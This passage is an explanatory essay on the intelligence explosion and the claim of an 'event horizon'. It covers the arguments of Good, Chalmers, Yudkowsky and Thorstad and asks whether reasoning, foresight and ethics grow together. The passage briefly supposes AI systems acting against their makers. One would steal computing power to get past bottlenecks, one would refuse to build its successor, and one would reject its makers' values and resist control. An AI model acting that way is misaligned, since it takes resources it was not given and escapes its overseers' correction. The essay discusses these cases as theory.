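# The intelligence explosion, the growth of reasoning and ethics, and the "event horizon" claim

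## What the claim says and where it comes from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence rises so fast that it transforms the world. Writers disagree about whether its defining feature is the speed of change, the impossibility of predicting what comes next, or an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence far beyond the human level, driven by machines that design better machines. It would end in a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

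According to a broader version of the intelligence explosion idea, analytical reasoning, extrapolation and ethical evaluation improve one another, so all three grow exponentially. This growth would carry events past an "event horizon", and people before or outside the explosion could neither predict nor understand what lies beyond it.

### The history of the word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well, as 1/x does at zero, where its value goes to infinity. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to human history. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his late friend, recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technology and changing ways of life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam paraphrased the conversation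 in a single sentence that doesn't mention thinking machines. Later writers have gone beyond what he reported. For example, Prasad (2019), in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, says von Neumann claimed that progress was nearing a mathematical singularity.

The idea of self-improving machines came from elsewhere. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design an even cleverer one, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. Prasad lists three later works: Stanislaw Lem's 1981 novel about a military AI that raises its own intelligence, a 1983 magazine piece by the novelist Vernor Vinge, and a 1985 paper in which Ray Solomonoff set out six milestones on the way to infinite intelligence in finite time. Vinge tied the word "singularity" to self-improving machines, and his *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*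 (1993) is the best-known statement of the idea.

After that, the meanings of "singularity" diverged. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), wrote of an event horizon in history that is as hard to see past as a black hole's. Singularity University, a private institute that Kurzweil co-founded, used the word so loosely that, according to Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, it came to mean little more than the kind of disruption digital photography brought to film. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), reserves it for infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that AI had already passed the event horizon, and in October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. Nobody could yet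 confirm either statement under Hutter's definition, whereas under Singularity University's a singularity was already under way when digital cameras displaced film.

### Three schools under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to clear up confusion about the singularity by dividing ideas about it into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one (Yudkowsky, 2007).

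Kurzweil's school of accelerating change holds that people expect about as much change as they have lived through, while technological change speeds up because technology helps produce more technology. In its strong form, the school holds that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely. The event horizon school, which Yudkowsky traces to Vinge, holds that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and that the resulting future will differ in kind from anything people have known. Its strong form is that only a mind at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind could predict what it would do, so the future after such a mind is absolutely unpredictable. The intelligence explosion school, to which Good and Yudkowsky himself belong, holds that intelligence produces technology, and that a feedback loop forms once technology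 also produces intelligence. In its strong form, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as fissions do in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence rises to superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. If computers, batteries and gene sequencing kept improving by a steady percentage each year while every designer remained an ordinary human, change would accelerate without an intelligence explosion or an event horizon. If a laboratory built a machine cleverer than anybody, but the machine could not find a way to build a better one, its behaviour might baffle everyone, but there would be no explosion. An explosion could also follow a century of stagnation, and its outcome might be partly predictable. Yudkowsky argues that a mind able to rewrite itself precisely would tend to keep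 its original motives, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. If so, an outsider who knew those motives would know something about the outcome.

In Yudkowsky's view, the core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might make predictions about 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Doing so contradicts the event horizon school by making predictions at all, and the explosion school by assuming that progress will keep its old pace. This is awkward for the three-part claim, which takes its exponential growth from one school and its horizon from another, because extending a regular growth curve is a way of making predictions.

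### Reasoning, extrapolation and ethics

Analytical reasoning means drawing correct conclusions from what is known. For example, a motorist hears the starter click, sees that the headlamps are dim, and concludes that the battery is flat. In an intelligence explosion, the conclusions that matter most are about how to build better AI.

Extrapolation means using what is known to predict what nobody has yet seen, such as the result of an experiment or the consequences of an act. A baker who knows her sales on wet Mondays and on days when the fair is in town has to extrapolate to decide how many loaves to bake the first time the fair falls on a wet Monday.

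Ethical evaluation means judging which ends and acts are good or permissible. For example, a landlord with a legal right to evict a family in December might ask himself whether he ought to. Whether he acts on his answer is a matter of ethical conduct, which can be poor even when the judgment is good.

The argument for mutual improvement is roughly that analysis, forecasting and ethics each improve the others. Better analysis gives better forecasts, so a baker who understands why her customers stay at home in the rain will guess better about a day without precedent. Better forecasts show the consequences that ethical judgments depend on, and a landlord may judge an eviction differently once he foresees where the family will sleep. Better ethics directs analysis toward problems worth solving. The influence is also supposed to run in the opposite direction. Analysis exposes contradictions among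 a person's moral judgments, good forecasts spare analysts experiments that would have failed, and an honest forecaster does not distort the numbers to please a client.

All of this is plausible, but none of it is guaranteed. Better foresight also helps a swindler, who needs to predict how his victim will behave.

### Who has made the three-part claim

No standard text seems to state all three parts of the claim together. The closest early statement concerns people and comes from the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet, whose *Sketch* of human progress was published in 1795, after his death. Prasad, in *Back to the Future* (2017), reads it as an argument that intellectual, technological and ethical knowledge all grow faster than linearly. In this reading, science and education improve each other, and moral progress speeds up along with them.

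Condorcet also relied on extrapolation but reached the opposite conclusion. In *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, he asked why, if past experience lets people foresee probable events, anyone should think it fanciful to sketch mankind's destiny from its history. He came closest to joining the three abilities, yet he had no event horizon and thought an accelerating future was foreseeable in outline. He also did not commit himself to steady exponential growth. In *Progress of the Human Mind*, he set no limit to the perfection of human faculties but expected the pace to vary.

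Prasad explains this progress with Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose each member of a group has a better than even chance of judging a true-or-false statement correctly, independently of the others, and reports the judgment honestly. The majority is then more reliable than its members, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority of a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of a group of 101 about 98%. Better collective judgments improve teaching, which makes individuals more reliable, and medicine, which makes the population larger. Both changes improve the next round of judgments.

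This supports the modern claim less than it appears to. The theorem assumes honesty rather than proving it, so Prasad wants institutions that encourage altruism, since people could otherwise use the explosion for malevolent purposes. The quantity that grows is also a probability, which cannot exceed 1. Once it reaches 98%, it can rise only two more percentage points, so growth must level off even if the circle is unbroken. Thomas Malthus, who responded to the *Sketch* in 1798 without knowing the theorem, objected more generally that past geometric growth in knowledge does not imply future geometric growth.

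*The Ethical Event Horizon* (Fly, 2025) is the modern text closest to the claim. Fly starts from the finding that human working memory holds about four chunks of information, and argues that people therefore trace only near causes and effects. His example is the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The bystander sees a mechanical failure, but a superintelligence might trace decades of maintenance schedules and budget decisions, then project how regulators and public attitudes would respond to either choice. In Fly's account, some ethical implications would be entirely beyond human comprehension. He applies the same horizon to analysis, projection and ethics, but argues only that greater processing power would improve comprehension, not that ethics would in turn sharpen reasoning. Fly also leaves open whether seeing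 more causes and effects amounts to better ethical judgment.

Other writers treat ethical progress as something people would have to work for. Leong's *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* suggests that AI laboratories should aim for an explosion of wisdom instead of one of intelligence, which would make little sense if greater intelligence automatically brought wisdom. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* counts norms on the rights of digital beings among the "grand challenges" of an explosion, and warns that many of these challenges will not go well by default. The three-part claim combines Good's loop of machines designing machines, Condorcet's accelerating moral progress, and the horizon of Vinge and Kurzweil.

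### What "exponential" means

In everyday speech, "exponential" means fast. Strictly, linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. Super-exponential growth has a percentage rate that keeps rising, so it eventually overtakes every exponential.

The last column of the table below follows an argument that Hutter quotes from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky. Computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research. Machines with human-level ability then take over the research. Their first doubling also takes two years, but it makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on.

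| Year | Linear: adds 0.5 a year | Exponential: doubles every 2 years | Super-exponential: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |
| 10 | 6 | 32 | no finite value |

The intervals of 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on add up to four years, at which point the last column reaches infinity. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent a literal one, though he thinks growth could continue for a very long way before reaching physical limits. Super-exponential growth doesn't always produce a singularity. A quantity that grows by 10% in one year, 11% in the next, 12% in the year after, and so on will eventually outgrow every exponential but remain finite on every date.

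At year 2 the three columns are identical, so a short record may fit all of them. The exponential column has no special date because the percentage growth rate is the same every year, and the curve never "goes vertical". If all three abilities grew exponentially, that alone would not produce a horizon. A horizon would need another cause, such as machines overtaking people.

Economic history provides some precedent for a rising rate of growth. The economist Robin Hanson, whose figures Hutter repeats, estimated that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years once farming began, and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. Growth is roughly exponential within each era and super-exponential across them, though three eras are a very small sample.

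Measuring growth also requires a unit. Engineers can count calculations per second, and forecasters can measure how far their predictions miss. There is no agreed unit for ethical evaluation, so it is hard to say what doubling it would mean.

### Four questions

The claim comes apart into four questions, which organise what follows.

1. Does reasoning improve the making of reasoners? This is the loop of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build better ones still. It need not wait for a machine that equals a human. A commenter on the *FAI FAQ draft*, an introductory text on the singularity, pointed out that humans have not designed computers unaided for decades, and that a slowly shrinking human share would give a different growth curve from a sudden take-off at human level.
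2. Does extrapolation improve it too? A system that could foresee which experiments will fail would not have to run them.
3. Does ethics rise with both, and does it feed back into them? Ethical evaluation could improve without making anyone better at building AI, and the reverse is just as possible.
4. Can outsiders see past the result? An outsider, in Hutter's sense, is an ordinary human who watches without being sped up. Prediction and understanding can come apart here: a child can predict from an almanac an eclipse she could not explain, and a physicist who understands dice cannot call the next throw.

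Different kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and one kind can't replace another. An argument shows what follows if its premises hold. Gandhi's pill makes it plausible that a mind would keep its present motives if it used them to judge changes to itself, but it doesn't show whether anyone will build such a mind. A model puts numbers on the premises and shows how much the conclusion depends on each. In Condorcet's theorem, lowering each voter's chance of being right from 60% to 40% reduces the chance that a majority of 101 voters is right from about 98% to about 2%.

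Experiments can show causation, but only for the tasks and scale tested, and a loop that works for one round may stall in the third. Company records cover real work on a scale few outsiders can match, but the company decides what to count and has a product to sell. Surveys show what specialists believe and how widely they differ. Agreement among specialists is weaker evidence when they have all read the same few papers, because the jury theorem assumes independent judges.

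A forecast can be checked only after the fact, and a forecaster who was right in one period may be wrong in the next. Ulam remembered that most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War came true. Von Neumann also thought another calamity was extremely likely almost immediately after the war, but it did not happen.

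## The philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good opened his 1965 article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that the survival of mankind depended on building such a machine early. His argument that it would set off an intelligence explosion takes one paragraph and runs roughly as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
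2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's definition implies that the machine could design better machines than people can, but not that an explosion would follow, though he called the explosion unquestionable. An explosion takes many rounds of design, and Good argued for only one. A toolmaker can use a lathe to cut a more accurate screw, fit that screw to the lathe, and cut an even more accurate one. Whether the hundredth screw is far better than the tenth depends on the steel, the bearings and the temperature of the workshop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this objection to Good, arguing that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to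 find or if something other than intelligence slows the cycle of redesign.

Good (1962) had already noticed that the chain could break because a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. His 1965 paragraph says the machine is the last invention people need make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often leave out that condition, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include it in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. It concerns how well an explosion would go rather than whether one would happen.

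### From AI to AI++

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) tried to add a premise that Good's argument lacks, about what happens from one machine to the next. He defines AI as at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ as more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion.

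1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon afterwards" to mean within decades. This timetable is cautious compared with that of Good, who expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Each line of the argument also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a nuclear war or a loss of interest, that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Chalmers defines the term this narrowly because the argument would be almost trivial if anything that prevents a singularity counted as a defeater.

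Chalmers gives two reasons to expect AI at all. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. Some philosophers object that the brain doesn't work like a digital computer, or that something could imitate human behaviour perfectly and understand nothing. Neither objection weakens the argument much, because it allows for any kind of machine and he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. A system that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

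The move from AI to AI+ depends on how people reach AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to reliably produce geniuses that way. Simulating a brain more exactly doesn't help much either, since a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning looks extendible, because engineers can improve a learning algorithm and train it for longer.

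Chalmers argues from AI+ to AI++ by applying Good's reasoning to each machine in turn. Suppose people build a machine that is more intelligent than they are, and therefore better at designing machines. It can build a better machine than any that people can build, including itself, and the new machine can do the same. To reach AI++, the improvements must not dwindle. Chalmers therefore relies on his proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

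### The arithmetic of proportionality

The table below follows three lines of machines. Each begins with a designer whose capability is 100 and whose first machine is 10% better.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the one before | Gains of 10%, 10%/2, 10%/3 and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 | 133 | 118 | 119 |
| 7 | 195 | 121.2 | 129 |
| 49 | about 10,700 | 121.4 | 155 |

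With proportionality, capability roughly doubles in seven generations and passes a hundred times its starting value in 49. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, and capability never exceeds about 121.4. The last column shows gains that shrink more gently. Capability then has no ceiling, but it takes more than 600 generations to double. A critic of the intelligence explosion therefore only needs to show that returns fall quickly, not that intelligence has a limit.

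The table has no dates. Chalmers treats a speed explosion, like the ever-shorter doublings in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, as a separate idea that could happen with or without an explosion in intelligence. Together, the two explosions would produce infinitely many 10% gains in a finite time. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a literal singularity requires generation times that add up to a finite total and gains that add up to an infinite one. The line of machines that is stuck below 121.4 would therefore stay below it even if the generation time were halved.

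The result also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If each machine scores twice as high as the last, a logarithmic scale shows the same progress as equal steps. Chalmers concedes that any measure on which his argument works can almost certainly be rescaled into one on which it fails. He therefore asks for a measure that fits what people ordinarily mean by far greater intelligence.

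Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is thin. He suggests that a 10% gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs, so that the next gain would be larger than 10%. He also points to Alan Turing, whom he considers only slightly more able as a designer than an average person, yet who designed a computer when the average person designed nothing of importance. David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that Turing worked when computing was new and easy discoveries were plentiful, so his success is poor evidence about the fortieth generation of AI systems. Thorstad also thinks that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. If so, the example concerns design ability, not intelligence. It's also unclear whether Turing's machines could design anything, or whether the gap between Turing and everyone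 else was small.

I think Thorstad wins this exchange.

Chalmers's fallback is that proportionality need only hold for one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. But if each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, even a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations, and the example of Turing is evidence about only one of them.

### Obstacles

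Chalmers sorts the ways an explosion might fail into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles.

Structural obstacles would prevent any capacity from amplifying itself. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, they might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or each improvement might bring smaller gains. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the upper limit, and he regards diminishing returns as the most serious structural problem. He also considers whether small improvements might lead to a dead end, as a walker who only goes uphill can get stuck on a foothill. He answers that a designer can see a higher peak in the distance and jump to it.

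With a correlation obstacle, one capacity explodes but others improve little. Machines might keep getting better at programming without getting any better at solving scientific problems or making peace.

Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, can be circumstantial, such as a war or a shortage of resources. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of something like energy. Other defeaters are motivational. People might decide not to build AI+, governments might forbid it, or AI+ systems might not want successors, which was Good's worry about the selfish machine. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely. A believer in the singularity could answer that it takes only one AI+ that badly wants to build a better one. Chalmers accepts this only if that system comes first, because otherwise earlier AI+ systems might restrain it.

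### Whether foresight and ethics would come along

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't assume intelligence is a single thing. It uses a self-amplifying capacity, G, and another capacity, H, that people care about. G might be programming ability and H a particular kind of reasoning. If H rises with G, an explosion in G also increases H. An explosion in analytical reasoning would have to increase the capacities for extrapolation and ethical evaluation in the same way.

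Chalmers requires only a weak link between G and H, which he calls loose tracking. It means that for any level of H, however high, some level of G guarantees it. Under strict tracking, H would grow at least in proportion to G. Loose tracking is enough to make H superhuman eventually, but not to make it grow exponentially. Suppose H rises by one point whenever G doubles. As G goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, H goes from 0 to 1, 2 and 3. The claim that reasoning, foresight and ethics all grow exponentially therefore requires strict tracking, which Chalmers's argument doesn't establish.

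The link between skill at designing AI systems and skill at extrapolation is easy to defend inside AI research. Choosing an experiment involves guessing its result, so a better designer is already, in part, a better forecaster. The link is weaker elsewhere. AI researchers can learn from a failed experiment within days and run another, but nobody can rerun an election. In some subjects, large gains in skill also improve forecasts only slightly. If the errors in a weather forecast double every day, a forecaster whose measurements become twice as accurate every year can extend the useful forecast by only one day a year. In others, skill makes no difference, since no amount of intelligence raises the chance of guessing a fair die's next throw above one in six. For extrapolation to improve along with AI design, skill at predicting AI experiments would have to transfer to other subjects, and those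 subjects would have to be predictable.

It is less clear that ethical evaluation would improve with intelligence. Chalmers suggests that intelligence might correlate well with the ability to calculate and less well with wisdom. But moral judgment may be partly reasoning, so a system that is good at finding contradictions in a proof might also find them in a moral code. If so, ethical evaluation would improve too, though conduct would still depend on motivation. Thorstad raises a similar possibility in a footnote, where he says that better moral reasoning, combined with suitable motivation, would challenge the orthogonality thesis, according to which almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

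Chalmers also describes an indirect link, in which G can bring the ability to build systems that have H without bringing H itself. A brilliant designer might be miserable and still know how to build a happy machine. A machine with no talent for ethics might be able to build a successor that has it. But it would have to choose to do so, which makes ethical progress depend on the motives of earlier machines.

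Chalmers comes closest to the three-part claim when he remarks that G and H could be jointly self-amplifying, so that high values of both lead to significantly higher values of each. For ethics, this would mean that better ethical judgment in one machine made its successors better at analysis. Perhaps an honest research machine would report failed experiments that a dishonest one would hide. That would help, but honesty is a matter of conduct, and a simple rule against lying might produce it without any fine moral judgment. The benefit is also limited, because once a machine reports all its failed experiments, its successors can't report a larger share of theirs.

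### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human-level general intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow fast enough for long enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

Thorstad first considers how much growth an intelligence explosion would require. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Most writers have faster growth in mind. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18. Fast growth also tends to stop. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model predicted that it would reach infinity by 2026. A 2019 United Nations projection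 has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that the claim of sustained growth on the scale of an intelligence explosion is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence.

One reply is to make a weaker claim. *Rebooting the Singularity*, co-written by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still change what AI systems can do within a short time, in ways that matter for safety. This position is sensible, but it gives up much of what the event horizon claim needs, because a short burst of progress might be dangerous without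 producing minds that nobody can understand.

Another reply is that growth has accelerated before, as in Hanson's figures for the farming and industrial eras, so further acceleration would not be so extraordinary. But those figures measure economic output, not intelligence. Thorstad defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability, so his objection that the intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim depends largely on his other four objections.

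Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Moore's law held between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry spent vastly more on research, while each unit of research became eighteen times less productive. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't help, because the difficulty lies in the problem, whoever is working on it.

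He is right that the problems get harder, but research effort can grow too. If computers had been doing the semiconductor research themselves, they would have needed about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 to keep Moore's law going. Over that period, doubling every two years multiplies computing power by about three million. Even if useful research had grown only as the fifth root of computing power, it would have grown about twentyfold, enough to keep up. This calculation shows that harder problems alone don't rule out an explosion, though it can't show that one would have happened, because it ignores factories, materials and everything else that thinking can't replace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes the same two factors in a model, in which an explosion occurs only if the growth in research capacity outweighs the rising difficulty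 of new ideas.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the fullest argument that a mind's efforts to improve itself would lead to an intelligence explosion. He asks how much more intelligent a mind becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself, and illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, each neutron leads, through fission, to an average of k new neutrons. The reaction grows exponentially if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006. Its output doubled every two minutes because some of the neutrons arrived late. With the same k and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

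Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI. If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles. For instance, if performance grows only as the base-10 logarithm of effort, a machine that invests 1,000 units of work gets 3 back, and reinvesting those 3 raises its return to just 3.001. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy. If k is well above 1 and the machine can reinvest quickly, without waiting for new chip factories, the result is an intelligence explosion.

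He leans towards expecting an explosion for two reasons. First, people have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computing to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to make equivalent improvements to itself. Self-improving machines could then do more than the record of human research suggests. Second, in human evolution, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so each gain in intelligence doesn't seem to have required exponentially more natural selection.

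The point about reinvestment answers Thorstad's examples well, since nobody used new drugs or better crops to build better researchers. The evolutionary evidence is weaker. Yudkowsky calls his summary of it "incredibly oversimplified", and a problem that was easy to solve by natural selection might be hard for an engineer, or the reverse.

Bostrom's argument for rising returns is weaker. He models a system's rate of improvement as the design effort that goes into it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement takes. If effort grows in step with intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential. Bostrom gets infinite intelligence in 18 months by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. His evidence is Moore's law, where he supposes that roughly constant effort kept doubling the capacity of machines. In the working paper that preceded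 his article, Thorstad (2022) replies that the effort was far from constant, as the eighteenfold fall in productivity shows. Intelligence also did not double each time hardware capacity did.

Thorstad's third objection concerns bottlenecks. If an algorithm spends nine-tenths of its time on steps that a machine can speed up and one-tenth on steps that it can't, no improvement will make the whole more than ten times faster. Likewise, if a research project takes nine months of thinking and one month of waiting for an experiment, infinitely fast thinkers still need a month. Building chip factories, mining materials and generating electricity also take time.

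Yudkowsky replies that intelligent agents work around obstacles. Uranium bricks don't push out a control rod, but an AI short of computing power might look for methods that need less, or buy or steal more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that economic growth could pay for more computing power and data, which might ease bottlenecks even if the AI finds no workaround. Some bottlenecks may be hard to remove, however. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports a theoretical result by Zenil that language models that train themselves can't improve without limit unless they have a lasting supply of outside information or a kind of symbolic modelling that they now lack. But limited improvement can still be large. A research programme that runs ten times faster does a decade's work in a year, even if it never speeds up further.

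Thorstad's fourth objection is that growth runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together creates heat that is hard to remove. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits, but sees little reason to think that human intelligence is close to them. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level thought is physically possible on much less power than a data centre uses. A limit far above the human level would eventually end an explosion but would not prevent one. This does not refute Thorstad's more modest point that finding a way around each limit takes time, and that growth is likely to slow in the meantime.

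Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much less than proportionately as hardware improves. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power went with only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

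The difficulty is again the choice of units. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly on the Elo scale, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade. This is the rescaling problem that Chalmers conceded. It prevents Thorstad from treating linear Elo gains as proof that intelligence grows slowly, and his opponents from treating the growing odds as proof that it grows fast. Progress also comes from people improving algorithms, not only from hardware. *Rebooting the Singularity* cites evidence from machine learning that makes strong growth plausible, an empirical claim that can't be settled by arguing over definitions.

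### Premises that need measurement

Argument alone can show that an intelligence explosion is possible and what it would require. Nothing in the idea of a machine that designs machines makes human intelligence a natural stopping point. If gains stay proportionate for enough generations, superintelligence follows unless something intervenes. But whether gains do stay proportionate is an empirical question, which analyzing the meaning of "intelligence" can't answer.

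*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* centres on how much a one-unit increase in the capabilities of one generation of models raises the capabilities of the next. Researchers would need to measure this return, how quickly it falls as the easy ideas run out, how long a generation takes, and how far more intellectual labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. They would also need to measure Chalmers's links between capacities. They could test whether systems that get better at programming also get better at forecasting or moral judgment, and whether improvement in either makes the next system easier to build.

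Fermi understood how neutrons behave in uranium well enough to calculate that his pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers. Yudkowsky doesn't think anyone understands thinking well enough to make such a precise prediction about self-improving AI. He hopes only for an answer to the coarser question of whether it would grow explosively at all.

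## Philosophical arguments on whether better reasoning brings better ethics

Ethics could take part in an intelligence explosion only if better reasoning produced truer ethical judgments, those judgments changed conduct, and the better judgment or conduct sped up further gains in reasoning. Any of these steps could fail while the others hold. A landlord might conclude through reasoning that evicting a family in December is wrong and evict them anyway. He might also let them stay but get no better at anything else as a result.

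### From reasoning to moral truth

Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. Chalmers reasons that if intelligence goes with rationality, and rationality with morality, an intelligence explosion would also bring a "morality explosion", and the resulting AI++ would presumably be benign. The AI++ would also be harder to control, since a machine that improved on its makers' ethics might reject the values they gave it. But Chalmers notes that Kant may have meant a kind of rationality that already includes morality, and a machine could be brilliant at designing chips without having that kind of rationality. Chalmers leans towards David Hume's opposing view.

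The American philosopher Alan Gewirth, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), tried to prove that a rational agent cannot reject morality without contradicting itself. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. Anyone who acts has a purpose and regards it as good.
2. Pursuing any purpose takes freedom and some basic well-being, so every agent must regard these as necessary goods.
3. So every agent must claim a right to them.
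4. The agent's only ground for this claim is that it acts for purposes.
5. Other agents have the same ground, so consistency requires granting them the same right.

If the proof works, a sufficiently rational machine would have to respect human freedom whatever its makers built it to do. Alasdair MacIntyre objected to the third step, because needing something doesn't commit anyone to claiming a right to it. A burglar needs darkness but doesn't think the council has a duty to turn off the street lamps. A machine could likewise defend its electricity supply without thinking it had a right to electricity.

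Peter Singer's argument in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) is less ambitious and more plausible. He compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step on cannot tell in advance how far it will take them. Early humans cared mainly about their relatives and about those who returned favours. When they had to justify their conduct to the rest of the group, appealing to their own interests convinced nobody, so they had to give reasons that applied to every member. Once they reasoned impartially within the group, its boundary began to look arbitrary. People then extended the same reasoning to other tribes, to humanity as a whole and to animals that can suffer.

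This argument fits some of the history of moral reform, such as the abolition of slavery, but it starts with someone who has to answer to others. A machine that depended on nobody might never begin to reason this way. Becoming more consistent can also make a person's conduct either better or worse. A man who notices that he treats foreigners worse than his neighbours could become consistent by treating his neighbours worse. Singer conceded in *Practical Ethics* that people who behave indefensibly aren't always irrational.

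Hume held that reason discovers facts and finds means, while ends come from feelings. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. His view still gives reasoning a large role in ethics. A cook who learns that lobsters feel pain may stop boiling them alive, but only because she already cared about pain. On Hume's account, a machine without that concern could learn everything about lobsters and still boil them alive.

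Moral anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks or feels. If they are right, reasoning can make ethical judgments better informed and more consistent, but not truer. Two flawless reasoners could disagree about whether a wilderness matters if nobody ever visits it, and no fact would show that either was wrong. They might still agree if they started with similar feelings, which is more likely among people than among machines because people share a long evolutionary history.

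### Orthogonality and two kinds of intelligence

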